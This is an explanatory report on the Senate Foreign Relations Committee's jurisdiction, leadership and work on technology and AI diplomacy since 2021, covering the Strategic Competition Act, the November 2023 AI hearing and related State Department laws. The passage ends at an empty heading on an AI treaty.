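# The Senate Foreign Relations Committee and technology diplomacy since 2021: from Menendez to Cardin to Risch

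## What can the committee do about AI, and who has led it since 2021?

The 22 members of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee write the laws that govern the State Department and foreign aid, review treaties before the full Senate votes on them, and question the president's nominees for ambassador. The committee's *Committee Membership* page lists Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, as chair and Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). Bob Menendez and Ben Cardin, both Democrats, held the chair before Risch, and another Democrat, Chris Coons of Delaware, will probably take it in January 2027.

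The committee influences AI mostly through technology diplomacy, the use of alliances, standards bodies, aid, agreements and sanctions to shape how other countries build, buy and govern technology. It has much less say over export controls, which ban or require a license for the sale of goods such as advanced AI chips to certain buyers. That is awkward for a committee so interested in China, because much of the debate about China and AI is about chips.

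### What the rules cover

Rule 1 of the committee's current rules, adopted on May 13, 2025, lists 19 subjects, but neither AI nor export controls is among them (*U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations Rules of Procedure*, Congressional Record, 2025). Several of the subjects do bear on technology: the diplomatic service, foreign assistance (including "technical" assistance), treaties and executive agreements, the United Nations, international conferences, and scientific affairs "as they relate to foreign policy".

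A chair can easily justify a hearing on AI, because one of the committee's 19 subjects is relations with foreign nations generally, and Rule 1 also charges it with studying national security policy and international economic policy. Legislation is harder, because a bill must first be referred to the committee.

The committee is the only one in Congress that reviews treaties, because Rule 9 gives it that job in the Senate and the House has no role in approving them. A treaty stays on its calendar from one two-year Congress to the next until the committee sends it to the full Senate or recommends returning it to the president, or until the Senate takes it out of the committee's hands. A binding treaty on AI would go to this committee, but only if a president submitted one, and much AI diplomacy has avoided treaties. The committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic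 Competition* (2024), the printed record of a November 2023 hearing, includes a list of recent progress from Nathaniel Fick, then the State Department's ambassador for cyber and digital issues. He pointed to voluntary commitments by AI companies and a G7 code of conduct for developers, neither of which needed the Senate's consent.

The committee considers nominations far more often. Rule 10 sets a waiting period of five business days, which the chair and ranking member can waive together. It also requires a security clearance, a financial disclosure and a completed questionnaire before the committee can send a nominee to the full Senate. The committee vets the ambassador who leads the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, the State Department office that has handled cyber, digital and AI diplomacy since 2022. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chairman Risch Opening Statement at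 Nominations Hearing* names Adam Cassady as President Trump's choice for that job, one of five nominees at the hearing. The index in the Congressional Record's *Committee on Foreign Relations (Senate)* records the committee's report on him on April 30, 2026. The hearing lets senators question the country's chief technology diplomat before he starts work, though Cassady shared his with candidates for Cyprus and the UN.

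### What a chair controls

A chair's main asset is control of the committee's schedule. The committee meets on Wednesdays unless the chair directs otherwise, and the chair can call extra meetings and hearings at will. Roll Call's *Cardin to take Foreign Relations gavel after Menendez charges* described how a chair can use hearings to publicize favored causes and can bring favored bills to a business meeting, where the committee amends and votes on bills and nominations. Either the chair or a majority of the committee can refer a bill to a subcommittee. Under Rule 2, a subcommittee hearing that costs money needs approval from the chair or the full committee, unless the Senate has set aside funds for it.

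The chair also has a tool that the rules do not mention. Knickmeyer and Jalonick (2023), in *Menendez's indictment means a new Senate Foreign Relations Committee chairman*, reported that the chair can place holds on some foreign funding and arms sales. Menendez had used one to keep F-16 fighter jets from Turkey. Holds give the chair leverage over foreign governments, but they are little use against commercial sales of AI chips, which the Commerce Department licenses.

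The committee's rules protect the minority. Under Rule 3, the ranking member can call as many non-government witnesses as the majority does, so a chair cannot fill an AI panel with witnesses from one school of thought. Three members can also request a special meeting in writing, and if the chair does not call one within three days, a majority of the committee can.

Rule 4 is the committee's strictest rule. To report a bill or nomination (vote it out of committee and send it to the full Senate), a majority of members must be physically present, including at least one from each party, and a majority of those present must agree. With 22 members, the committee needs 12 present. *Business Meeting* (2025), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript for December 3, lists 12 Republicans and two Democrats, Shaheen and Jacky Rosen, at a meeting to consider six nominations. The Republicans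 made up the required majority on their own, but they could not have sent any nominee to the floor if Shaheen and Rosen had both been absent.

In principle, then, a united minority could stop the committee from acting by not attending. A majority can amend the rules with 72 hours' notice, but that also requires a member of the other party to be present. The meetings of 2025 look more like ordinary bargaining than brinkmanship. Risch opened the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2025) of June 18 by noting that he and the ranking member had worked on the agenda together. In September, at another *Business Meeting* (2025), he complained that "attendance is always an issue here".

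Under Rule 7, a Foreign Relations chair who wanted to subpoena documents from an AI company would need a majority vote of the committee, at a meeting or by proxy. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a client briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the Banking and Commerce committees generally need either a vote or the ranking member's agreement, while the chair of Homeland Security can act alone after notifying the ranking member. Each committee can rewrite its rules in January 2027.

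### Which AI questions belong to someone else

The U.S. Senate's Rule XXV assigns export controls to the Banking Committee and technology policy to the Commerce Committee. According to a May 2026 guide for congressional staff from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Banking oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Commerce also oversees the federal agency that writes technical standards, and Armed Services handles military AI. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, which gives it authority over chip export controls that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee lacks.

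The Senate refers each bill to the committee whose subject "predominates" in it, which generally means the subject that takes up the most text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*. Drafting can therefore affect which committee gets a bill. A short bill on chip licenses will go to Banking, but a long bill on alliances and aid can include technology provisions and still go to Foreign Relations, as the committee's Strategic Competition Act did in 2021.

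The Senate Banking Committee, rather than Foreign Relations, held the most watched AI hearing of late 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified on December 3 at a session that the Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* page describes as oversight of export controls. Senators of both parties asked about smuggling into China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that smuggling was happening. In his written statement, he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang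 hearing*).

Foreign Relations handles the diplomatic side of AI chip controls. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), describes a November rule that requires licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The committee could call in the State Department to explain whether those governments will help enforce the rule, but a bill to rewrite it would ordinarily start in the Banking Committee.

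Individual senators get around the limits of the committee's jurisdiction by also serving on other committees. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska chairs Foreign Relations' subcommittee on East Asia, but he questioned Huang as a member of Banking, and Mollman and Feldman report that he wanted subpoenas for Nvidia's board members. Ted Cruz of Texas chairs Commerce and also sits on Foreign Relations, according to his office's *Committee Assignments* page. A senator's record on AI therefore doesn't reliably show what Foreign Relations has done.

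### The subcommittees that touch technology

The committee has seven subcommittees, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Subcommittees* page gives their remits. None mentions AI, but three have a claim on parts of it:

- **East Asia, the Pacific, and International Cybersecurity Policy** handles relations with China and its neighbors, plus cybersecurity and space policy worldwide.
- **Multilateral International Development** (the full name is much longer) covers the UN and its agencies, intellectual property and "technology transfer", meaning the movement of know-how across borders.
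- **State Department and USAID Management** reviews the department's budget and operations, which include its technology offices.

Official lists give the leaders for each Congress. The list for the 117th is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Risch and Chairman Menendez Announce SFRC Subcommittee Assignments*, which Jewish Insider's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee announces subcommittee assignments* (2021) dates to March 2021. The list for the 118th is the February edition of the committee's *Membership and Jurisdiction of Subcommittees* (2023), and the list for the 119th is the committee's *Shaheen, Risch Announce SFRC Subcommittee Assignments*.

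| Congress | East Asia (chair / ranking member) | Multilateral (chair / ranking member) | State Department management (chair / ranking member) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–22) | Ed Markey (D) / Mitt Romney (R) | Chris Coons (D) / Rob Portman (R) | Ben Cardin (D) / Bill Hagerty (R) |
| 118th (2023–24) | Chris Van Hollen (D) / Mitt Romney (R) | Tammy Duckworth (D) / John Barrasso (R) | Ben Cardin (D) / Bill Hagerty (R) |
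| 119th (2025–26) | Pete Ricketts (R) / Chris Coons (D) | Mike Lee (R) / Tammy Duckworth (D) | Bill Hagerty (R) / Chris Van Hollen (D) |

The remits of the three subcommittees closest to technology have barely changed since 2021, so the committee did not reorganize itself to match any new interest in AI. Their leadership has changed more. The East Asia subcommittee has had a different chair in every Congress since then, and its current leaders, Ricketts and Coons, have both put forward bills on chips. Coons, the likely next chair of the full committee, has also led the Multilateral subcommittee, so he has held leadership posts on two of the three.

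### Who has held the chair, and why it changed hands

| Date | Event | Effect on the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Democrats take control of the Senate | Menendez becomes chair; Risch, the previous chair, becomes ranking member |
| September 22, 2023 | Federal prosecutors announce the indictment of Menendez for bribery | Menendez gives up the chair |
| September 27, 2023 | An official committee list names Cardin as chair | Cardin serves until January 2025 |
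| January 2025 | Republicans take control after the November 2024 election; Cardin retires | Risch becomes chair, Shaheen ranking member |
| March 2025 | Shaheen announces that she will not run again | The senior Democratic post will fall open in January 2027 |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win back the Senate | Coons is in line to become chair in January 2027 |

Knickmeyer and Jalonick report that prosecutors accused Menendez of taking cash and gold bars and of using his position as chair to help Egypt's government. He pleaded not guilty, and a jury convicted him in July 2024. Roll Call reports that he had stepped down once before, in 2015, over an earlier corruption case that ended without a conviction. Cardin replaced him both times. When he took over in 2023, Cardin had already announced his retirement, so he knew he would have about 15 months as chair.

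Risch was already the committee's senior Republican, so the election made him chair in January 2025. Shaheen became the ranking Democrat because Cardin had retired. At Marco Rubio's confirmation hearing for Secretary of State that month, she congratulated Risch on his new role and recalled that they had already led the Small Business Committee together (Rev, *Marco Rubio Confirmation Hearing*).

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) reports that Democrats flipped nine Republican seats and describes Coons as "set to chair" the committee. The majority party still has to choose its chairs formally, but Jenner & Block note that seniority usually matters most, and Coons ranks right after Shaheen. He will face a Republican president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Win Control of Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majority will concentrate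 on affordability and the Iran war, which may leave less time for technology.

None of these changes had anything to do with technology policy, which makes it easier to judge how much a chair matters. The 2023 handover is the cleaner comparison because the party in control and the president stayed the same. The September edition of *Membership and Jurisdiction of Subcommittees* (2023) also lists the same subcommittee leaders as the February one. In January 2025, control of the Senate and the White House changed along with the chair, so Risch's own preferences are only one possible cause of any later shift in the committee's AI work. He had also been the committee's top Republican all along.

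### The staff

Senators sit on several committees, so much of the detailed work falls to staff. Under Rule 14, staff work on bills, treaties and nominations, keep up with events abroad, and have a duty to propose their own ideas to the committee. They must also stay out of the day-to-day conduct of foreign affairs under the same rule. Majority staff report to the chair and minority staff to the ranking member, each through their own staff director. Staff can also depose witnesses at the committee's direction.

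The printed record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's November 2023 hearing on AI lists Damian Murphy as the Democratic staff director and Christopher Socha as the Republican one. Both had held the same jobs in February, under Menendez. Roll Call had predicted that the staff would stay, because Cardin had kept Menendez's staff in 2015. A new chair who inherits a staff probably changes course more slowly than one who brings in a new team.

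It is hard for outsiders to tell what the staff want. Rule 14 compares their relationship with the committee to that of a lawyer with a client, and they need permission to give public speeches or publish on foreign relations. Outsiders can infer their priorities only from reports, hearings and bills, which carry senators' names and have usually gone through some bargaining. Senators' remarks offer occasional glimpses. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2025) of October 22, Shaheen thanked the staff on both sides for an unusually long list of bipartisan bills and said the committee would not have got there without them. At the 2023 AI hearing, Cardin joked that he and Risch might combine some of their staff, after Risch gave an opening statement much like Cardin's.

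## What did the committee want from technology policy under Menendez?

Under Menendez, the committee wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in advanced technology and to write the international rules for it. Its main attempt to achieve this was the Strategic Competition Act of 2021, which Menendez negotiated with Risch and the committee approved 21 to 1. AI was a small part of the bill. The senators worried more about mobile networks, surveillance equipment and stolen research. The committee did not write sections specifically about AI until the summer of 2023, shortly before Menendez lost the chair.

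### Two starting points from July 2020

Both parties had already worked on China policy while Risch was chair. In July 2020 he introduced the STRATEGIC Act, a broad China bill. That month the Democratic staff of Menendez, then the ranking member, published *The New Big Brother*, a minority report on China's use and export of surveillance technology. Menendez introduced his own China bill in September.

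The Democratic staff's central concern was "digital authoritarianism", the use of digital products to watch, repress and manipulate people. They recommended a consortium of American companies to build an alternative to Chinese 5G equipment, a fund to promote digital rights and an academy to train cyber specialists. None of these appears among the section titles of the U.S. Senate's *Strategic Competition Act of 2021* (2021). Section 121 does call for a US-led international effort against digital authoritarianism, but only as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force.

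Risch got more of his own text into the joint bill. The findings in his updated version, the U.S. Senate's *STRATEGIC Act* (2021), match those in the joint bill nearly paragraph for paragraph. Both bills have sections with the same titles on standards bodies, Chinese subsidies, regulatory exchanges with allies and companies that steal intellectual property. Both would also have had the State Department help American companies move supply chains out of China. Because both texts date from 2021, some of the shared wording may have come from the negotiations rather than from Risch's 2020 original.

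Risch also made concessions. The joint bill's table of contents omits his sections on predatory pricing and on China's social credit system for companies, as well as an expert panel on protecting critical technologies. Some other changes were in tone. Risch's bill found that China had "no intention of reforming politically or economically", while the joint bill described the policies China had chosen.

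### What the bill offered on technology

None of the 94 section titles in the introduced bill mentions AI. The findings, the statement of policy and the sections on supply chains, infrastructure and digital connectivity mention it only once between them, in Section 4, which made it US policy to lead in critical technologies such as "next-generation telecommunications, artificial intelligence, quantum computing, semiconductors, and biotechnology".

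The same paragraph of Section 4 best summarizes what the committee wanted. The government would give companies incentives to develop these technologies, do more joint research with allies, and take a larger role in the bodies that set technical standards. It would also protect "chokepoints" in supply chains and work with allies on export controls, which the committee could endorse in this paragraph but could not write itself.

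The *Strategic Competition Act of 2021* would have required the State Department to set up programs with partner countries on technology and on aligning regulations, according to BillSponsor's summary (2021). Section 208 called for a technology partnership office at the department. A separate bill, the *Democracy Technology Partnership Act*, proposed an office with the same name and put AI first in its list of emerging technologies. That office would have worked with other democracies on standards, joint research, export controls and investment screening, according to FedScoop's *Senators envision International Technology Partnership to oppose China's dominance of emerging tech*.

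**Standards bodies** are the international groups that agree on how phones, networks and other devices work together. A company whose patented technology is included in a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses it, and governments can push for designs that suit their policies. Coons said his staff had helped write the provision on US and allied contributions to these bodies. He argued that China had missed 4G, was not missing 5G and intended to dominate 6G. Montgomery and Thompson (2021), in *What the U.S. Competition and Innovation Act Gets Right About Standards*, welcomed the attention to standards after the Senate passed the bill as part of a larger package.

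Section 121 also called for the United States to lead work on common principles for critical technologies, so that governments and others could not use the technologies to threaten democracy or human rights. This is the closest the section comes to AI governance, though it does not mention AI. Other sections covered surveillance technology in Latin America and digital security in Africa.

The bill authorized $15 million a year for experts who would help American companies, especially small ones, leave China or find suppliers elsewhere. The committee's amended version also barred help for entities with current or recent contracts with the Chinese government or military. The funding would have paid for consulting but could hardly have changed the chip industry.

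Risch's own priority was research. He told the committee that China had advanced by stealing American ideas, partly through universities. He wanted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the group of federal agencies that screens foreign investments for security risks, to review Chinese gifts and contracts worth $1 million or more. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, agreed that Chinese government money deserved attention but warned against driving away Chinese students and researchers.

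### What the business meeting changed

Menendez and Risch had already worked dozens of amendments into the text before the business meeting on April 21, 2021. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript records what happened to those with a bearing on technology, including some that senators chose not to offer:

| Senator | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Johnson (R) | Use the Open Technology Fund to help people get around China's internet firewall | Accepted before the meeting |
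| Chris Van Hollen (D) | A digital strategy for the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries | Accepted before the meeting |
| Chris Murphy (D) | Raise that corporation's investment cap from $60 billion to $100 billion | Adopted by voice vote |
| Jeff Merkley (D) | A federal group to monitor Chinese censorship | Adopted by voice vote |
| Ted Cruz (R) | A public list of films altered to please China | Failed, 11–11 |
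| Rand Paul (R) | Cut $10 billion a year from foreign aid to offset science spending | Failed, 2–20 |
| Chris Coons (D) | Further provisions on standards bodies | Not offered |
| Ron Johnson (R) | Easier export licensing for Taiwan | Not offered |

Merkley's group would have had a year to report on how China pressures American companies over speech, in fields from film to internet infrastructure. Cruz wanted the group to name the films that studios had changed. Merkley objected that this would turn a study of China into an attack on Hollywood, and the committee split evenly along party lines.

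The limits of the committee's jurisdiction came up repeatedly. Johnson held back his Taiwan export proposal because of them, and Coons held back extra language on standards bodies for similar reasons. Menendez told members that other chairs had contacted him to defend their committees' jurisdiction and that he wanted a bill that could survive on the Senate floor.

No senator mentioned AI in the debate on the bill. When members brought up specific technologies, they mostly talked about telecommunications. Van Hollen, for example, said that the Chinese company Huawei held 70 percent of Africa's 4G market.

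Rand Paul of Kentucky cast the only vote against the bill. He gave no reason during the roll call, but he had spent much of the meeting objecting to federal spending. He said it made no sense to borrow from China to counter China, and he attacked the National Science Foundation for funding frivolous research. Risch pointed out that the foundation's money was in a different bill.

### Into a larger package, and out again

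Risch had asked the Democratic leadership for a separate vote on the bill, but the Senate combined it with bills from other committees, including the Endless Frontier Act from Commerce and a trade bill from Finance, to form the US Innovation and Competition Act (Mangas (2021), in *China Competitiveness Legislation and U.S. House Committee Jurisdiction*). The package was more than 1,400 pages long and included $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, according to CSET (2021), a research center at Georgetown University. The Senate passed it 68 to 32 on June 8, 2021 (DLA Piper (2021)).

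The House passed its own package on February 4, 2022, and the Senate passed an amended version on March 28 (The Lobby News' *Strategic Competition Act of 2021* (2021)). The two chambers never agreed on a full text. Congressional leaders settled for a narrower bill on chip subsidies and scientific research, the CHIPS and Science Act, which left out the Foreign Relations Committee's part of the package. President Biden signed it in August 2022.

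The CHIPS and Science Act gave the State Department $500 million over five years to work with other governments on secure telecommunications and semiconductor supply chains. The committee wanted this kind of technology diplomacy, but the money came through the chip legislation.

Being in the larger package probably helped the Strategic Competition Act pass the Senate, since the package drew wide support partly because it funded chip factories and research. Being in the package probably hurt the act later, because leaders kept the chip and research funding when they had to cut the package down.

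### A bureau the State Department built first

Secretary of State Antony Blinken opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022 as an internal reorganization, without waiting for Congress. The House had passed a bill to create a similar office under an ambassador, as ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Bill to Put Up Cyber Diplomacy Bureau at State Department* reported, but the bill did not become law. The bureau's three policy units covered cyberspace security, communications policy and digital freedom, and none had AI in its name.

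The committee's first formal role in the bureau was considering Biden's nominee to lead it, Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer who had run a cybersecurity company. The committee sent his nomination to the full Senate, which confirmed him in September 2022 as the first ambassador to hold the post.

Congress wrote the bureau into law that December, in a State Department authorization act (a law that sets the department's structure and powers) attached to the annual defense bill. The act put a Senate-confirmed ambassador in charge of the bureau. It also made the bureau more secure than an internal order could, because a later secretary could have reversed an order alone. Still, the committee was ratifying a choice the department had already made. The 2021 bill had a section on a technology partnership office, but none of its section titles mentions a cyber bureau.

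### How one provision became law

The Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership shows how one part of the 2021 bill could outlast the rest. The State Department had started a program with that name in 2018. Section 122 of the Strategic Competition Act would have written it into law and authorized $100 million a year from 2022 to 2026. The program would help other countries expand secure internet access, improve their cybersecurity and adopt rules that favor an open internet. It was also meant to win sales for American companies and make countries less dependent on Chinese equipment.

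An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. Coons, who also worked on the State Department's budget, called the bill's funding levels "aspirational" at the business meeting and warned of difficult choices to come.

The 2021 package included the provision along with the rest of the committee's bill, but the CHIPS and Science Act omitted both. On June 15, 2023, Menendez and Risch tried again with a State Department authorization bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2043* (2023). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's revised text includes the partnership as Section 307, under its old title. By July 13, the Congressional Record (2023) had printed it as Section 6307 of a proposed addition to the defense bill, and it became law with the defense bill that December.

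The provision took more than two and a half years to pass, and it did so as a small part of a bill that Congress enacts every year. Menendez and Risch had drafted it, but Cardin was chair by the time it passed.

### AI gets its own sections

The revised 2023 authorization bill also treated AI differently. One section created a chief AI officer for the State Department, and another set up a task force on the use of AI in influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). The chief AI officer provision became law that December, along with the digital partnership.

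The committee had the same chair and ranking member as in 2021, so new leadership can't explain its new interest in AI. The most likely cause is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI a pressing subject across Washington. The measures were modest, though. The first dealt with how the department managed its own use of AI, and the second with a specific kind of misuse. Neither set out what the United States should seek from other governments on AI.

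The East Asia subcommittee had cybersecurity in its title but did little to fill that gap. Its most relevant hearing, in March 2022, was on attacks on free expression in Asia. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, testified about social media companies' role in spreading disinformation. The concern resembled that of the 2020 staff report, except that some of the companies at fault were now American.

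Democrats also tried to revive the larger project. In May 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced plans for a second China competition bill and asked committee chairs to draft its sections. He wanted to limit the flow of advanced technology and investment to China and to offer other countries an alternative to Chinese infrastructure loans. The infrastructure work suited Foreign Relations best. The effort had produced no law by September, when Menendez stepped down as chair.

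## How did the committee take up AI under Cardin?

Cardin held a full-committee hearing on AI on November 15, 2023, seven weeks after he became chair. He and Risch agreed that the State Department should work with other countries on rules for AI, and both doubted that voluntary rules would restrain China. Congress then passed much narrower laws, which gave the department a chief AI officer and authorized a fund for digital aid. The United States signed a binding treaty on AI in 2024, but the treaty never reached the committee.

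### Two similar opening statements

The hearing took place on the day President Biden was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping, shortly after Biden's October 30 executive order on AI and Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Both witnesses worked for the State Department. Nathaniel Fick dealt with other governments, while Matthew Graviss, the chief data and AI officer, ran AI projects inside the department. With no outside witnesses, only the senators could challenge the administration's account.

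Cardin complained that most discussion of AI had centered on the military and the private sector. He said that "making money or making war is too narrow" and that the State Department had to lead on global AI governance. He cited the real-time information it gets from embassies, its records of UN votes and economic trends, and its diplomats' ability to balance competing aims. He also wanted American values such as privacy and human rights to shape the rules, though he did not say which rules the diplomats should negotiate. He feared an AI arms race if the government left the matter to "generals without diplomats".

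One of Risch's two priorities was for the United States and its allies to set AI standards, do research together and protect the technologies that China was most likely to steal. The other was a workforce that could use data and AI in its daily work. He argued that better data could counter groupthink, but only if the department changed course when evidence showed that a policy was failing. He worried that adversaries might use AI to launch cyberattacks and target US forces more effectively, and that they might corrupt public databases so that the government's own models failed in a crisis.

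Cardin called his statement and Risch's "very comparable and very similar", and both senators did see a need for American leadership. They differed in emphasis, with Cardin giving more weight to values and Risch to threats. Risch's first priority closely matched the 2021 Strategic Competition Act, so AI was a new reason for him to back a policy he already supported.

### Why would China obey?

Fick began his account of US policy with voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which had promised to keep their models from giving the most dangerous answers, protect the models from hackers, and help people recognize AI-generated content. He said the commitments could be agreed quickly and did not slow innovation, and he called them a first step toward rules that governments could adopt.

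Cardin replied that this was fine for allies, but that China, Russia and North Korea would not follow the guidelines. He asked what incentives or penalties the department was negotiating. Risch asked whether anyone in the room thought China or Russia would comply with a norm when it didn't suit them. He recalled the early optimism about the internet. He also wondered how anyone could police a laboratory "with the door closed and locked" when some countries would not behave even in public.

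Fick gave both senators much the same answer, according to the committee's transcript. He said the United States should innovate faster than its rivals, use export controls to keep the most advanced chips from them, and build a broad coalition around shared norms. Adversaries would probably break the norms, but the coalition could then call them out with some moral authority. He conceded that controlling access to software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". North Korea had managed to build nuclear weapons under sanctions, he said, and developing advanced software would be much easier.

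This only partly answers the objection. Export controls are the one item on Fick's list that directly limits what China can build, and the Foreign Relations Committee does not write them. His concession about software also weakens them less than the other items, because chips are physical goods, though smugglers can get around the controls. Faster innovation might keep the United States ahead, but it would not stop a rival from misusing a slightly weaker system. Norms could influence countries that have not yet picked a side, but public criticism is a weak penalty for Russia, which had openly invaded Ukraine.

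Cardin said Congress had often pushed administrations to sanction bad actors, and he suggested it might have to do something similar for AI. He acknowledged that this would be harder when an attacker could hide the source. In a written question, he asked whether the G7's voluntary code for AI developers would lead to anything more enforceable. The department answered that domestic regulations might include enforceable measures, which could "inform international discussions", but it did not describe an international enforcement plan.

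Cardin also asked in writing whether China should have attended the Bletchley summit. The department answered that Britain had invited China, and that China's support for a declaration mentioning human rights and transparency helped align international norms with US interests. The second claim seems optimistic, given that Fick had just told the committee he did not expect adversaries to comply with such norms.

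### Allies, trade and nuclear weapons

Menendez, still a member of the committee, asked about the danger of a country letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Fick said that lethal systems needed a human in the loop and pointed to a political declaration on military AI, but he referred the question of enforcement to colleagues. Menendez also raised the treatment of workers who label data for AI systems, some of whom earn as little as $1 an hour. He asked for "a responsive answer" in writing. The printed record includes replies to written questions that Cardin, Coons and Brian Schatz of Hawaii submitted, but none to Menendez's.

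Ricketts was more worried about the European Union. He feared that its AI Act, then close to passage, would slow innovation at American companies or force them to build separate products for Europe. Fick shared much of his concern, saying that the act's first draft predated ChatGPT and that the current draft would hinder police cooperation and discourage people from starting AI companies in Europe. He had made the case to French President Emmanuel Macron the week before, and the most detailed lobbying he described at the hearing was aimed at allies rather than China.

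Tim Kaine of Virginia wanted Britain and Australia to stay close to the American approach because of AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership, part of which covers AI and other advanced technologies. He recalled that the administration had expected its AUKUS legislation to go through Armed Services until he explained that it belonged to Foreign Relations. Todd Young of Indiana asked where all the talks on AI rules were heading. Fick said the United States could form a new club of technologically advanced democracies, but that he and Secretary Blinken preferred to work through existing organizations.

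In the most awkward exchange, Chris Van Hollen asked whether anyone had consulted Fick before the US Trade Representative stopped backing digital trade rules at the World Trade Organization, including rules to protect the flow of data across borders. "I read about the decision in the press," Fick answered. Van Hollen argued that the retreat helped authoritarian governments force companies to store data locally, where officials could use it to spy on dissidents. Coons later asked in writing whether the decision reflected a consensus across the government. The State Department restated its support for the free flow of data but did not answer his question. Fick was the department's top technology diplomat, so his answer to Van Hollen suggests that the department was far from the leading role Cardin wanted for it.

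Van Hollen also asked about American influence in the main standards bodies, and Fick said the United States was strongly engaged in them. Jeanne Shaheen asked why Fick's opening statement had left out NATO, and he then called the alliance one of the country's leading technology partners. She also asked how the department would keep bias out of its AI systems, and Graviss pointed to staff training, better data and requirements for suppliers. John Barrasso of Wyoming asked about TikTok and intellectual property theft, and whether light regulation was best for American leadership. Fick saw a role for "appropriate regulation" but put the health of the innovation economy first.

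### The department's own use of AI

Graviss addressed Risch's second priority, the workforce. He told the committee that his office had received more than 350 requests for help with data and AI in three years, and that employees had taken 62,000 hours of related training. The department had sent a data scientist to the 2022 UN climate talks to model other countries' proposals during the negotiations. In a written answer, he added that the climate team had cut the time to prepare briefing materials on about 190 countries from nine hours to nine seconds.

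His main example was a machine learning system that helps decide which old diplomatic cables to declassify. It marks each one for release, continued secrecy or human review. The department said the system was more than 97 percent accurate in testing. Graviss said at the hearing that it reduced human effort by 60 percent, but he wrote in his statement that it was over 60 percent faster than manual review alone, even after counting the time people spent checking it. Taken literally, these claims differ, because work that goes 60 percent faster takes a little under 40 percent less time.

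The accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the system made. Releasing a secret is much worse than holding back a harmless cable, but a single percentage counts both errors equally. No senator asked about this, and the department offered no outside evaluation of the figures.

### What became law

Cardin closed the hearing by predicting "legislative action throughout 2024" on guardrails for AI. The first relevant law came in December 2023, when Congress attached a State Department authorization act to the defense bill. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 6303*, listed in AGORA, requires the department to have a chief AI officer, who oversees the responsible adoption of AI and advises the secretary of state on its ethical use.

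Graviss already had that job when he testified, so the law made an existing post permanent. The act also authorized a program, begun by the department the year before, to put a chief data officer in each of its bureaus. Congress had likewise written Fick's bureau into law in 2022 after the department created it.

The act went further on foreign aid, authorizing a new $150 million fund to help other governments with cybersecurity, digital connections and related technology, according to Spokojny (2024) in *Congress Passes State Department Authorization for Third Year in a Row*. Fick had asked for such a dedicated fund in his written answers to Cardin, but his request probably came too late to explain the provision, because defense bills take months to negotiate. The fund's purposes include ensuring that new technologies and standards support human rights, according to PolicyRisk's *Authorization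 of assistance and funding for cyberspace, digital connectivity, and related technologies*, a summary of the law as of April 2026.

Fick told Cardin that the department also expected to spend at least $7.5 million over five years on responsible AI abroad through the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership, which the same act wrote into law. This spending included AI Connect, a program to help poorer countries use AI and take part in global talks about it.

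The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2023 draft included a task force on AI-enabled influence operations, a threat that both Cardin and Risch raised at the hearing. That proposal was dropped, and the table of contents that Spokojny reproduces from the final act has no such section. The act did more for Risch's workforce priority, providing for data officers and changing promotion rules to reward expertise in emerging technology. However, the committee had drafted the AI officer provision under Menendez, so neither the hearing nor Cardin's arrival can explain it.

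Cardin's prediction for 2024 was too hopeful. Congress passed another State Department authorization act with that year's defense bill. The first title of the committee's *Department of State Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* covers workforce matters such as pay, recruitment and medical records. In *How Will FY 2025 NDAA Affect You*, Wong welcomed several of its provisions on behalf of the diplomats' union but warned in early 2025 that the department might not carry out all of them.

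The defense bill was also the last likely vehicle for AI legislation before that Congress ended, but negotiators left many AI bills out of it, according to the National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes two proposals from the same Congress that bore on diplomacy, neither of which became law. One concerned international research partnerships, and the other would have supported coalitions with like-minded governments on AI innovation and standards.

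The committee had fewer chances to advance bills of its own under Cardin. Its *Business Meetings of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2025) lists seven business meetings in 2023 before Menendez stepped down and five in the 15 months that followed. The 2024 election, which kept senators away from Washington, may explain part of the slowdown.

### The treaty that never arrived

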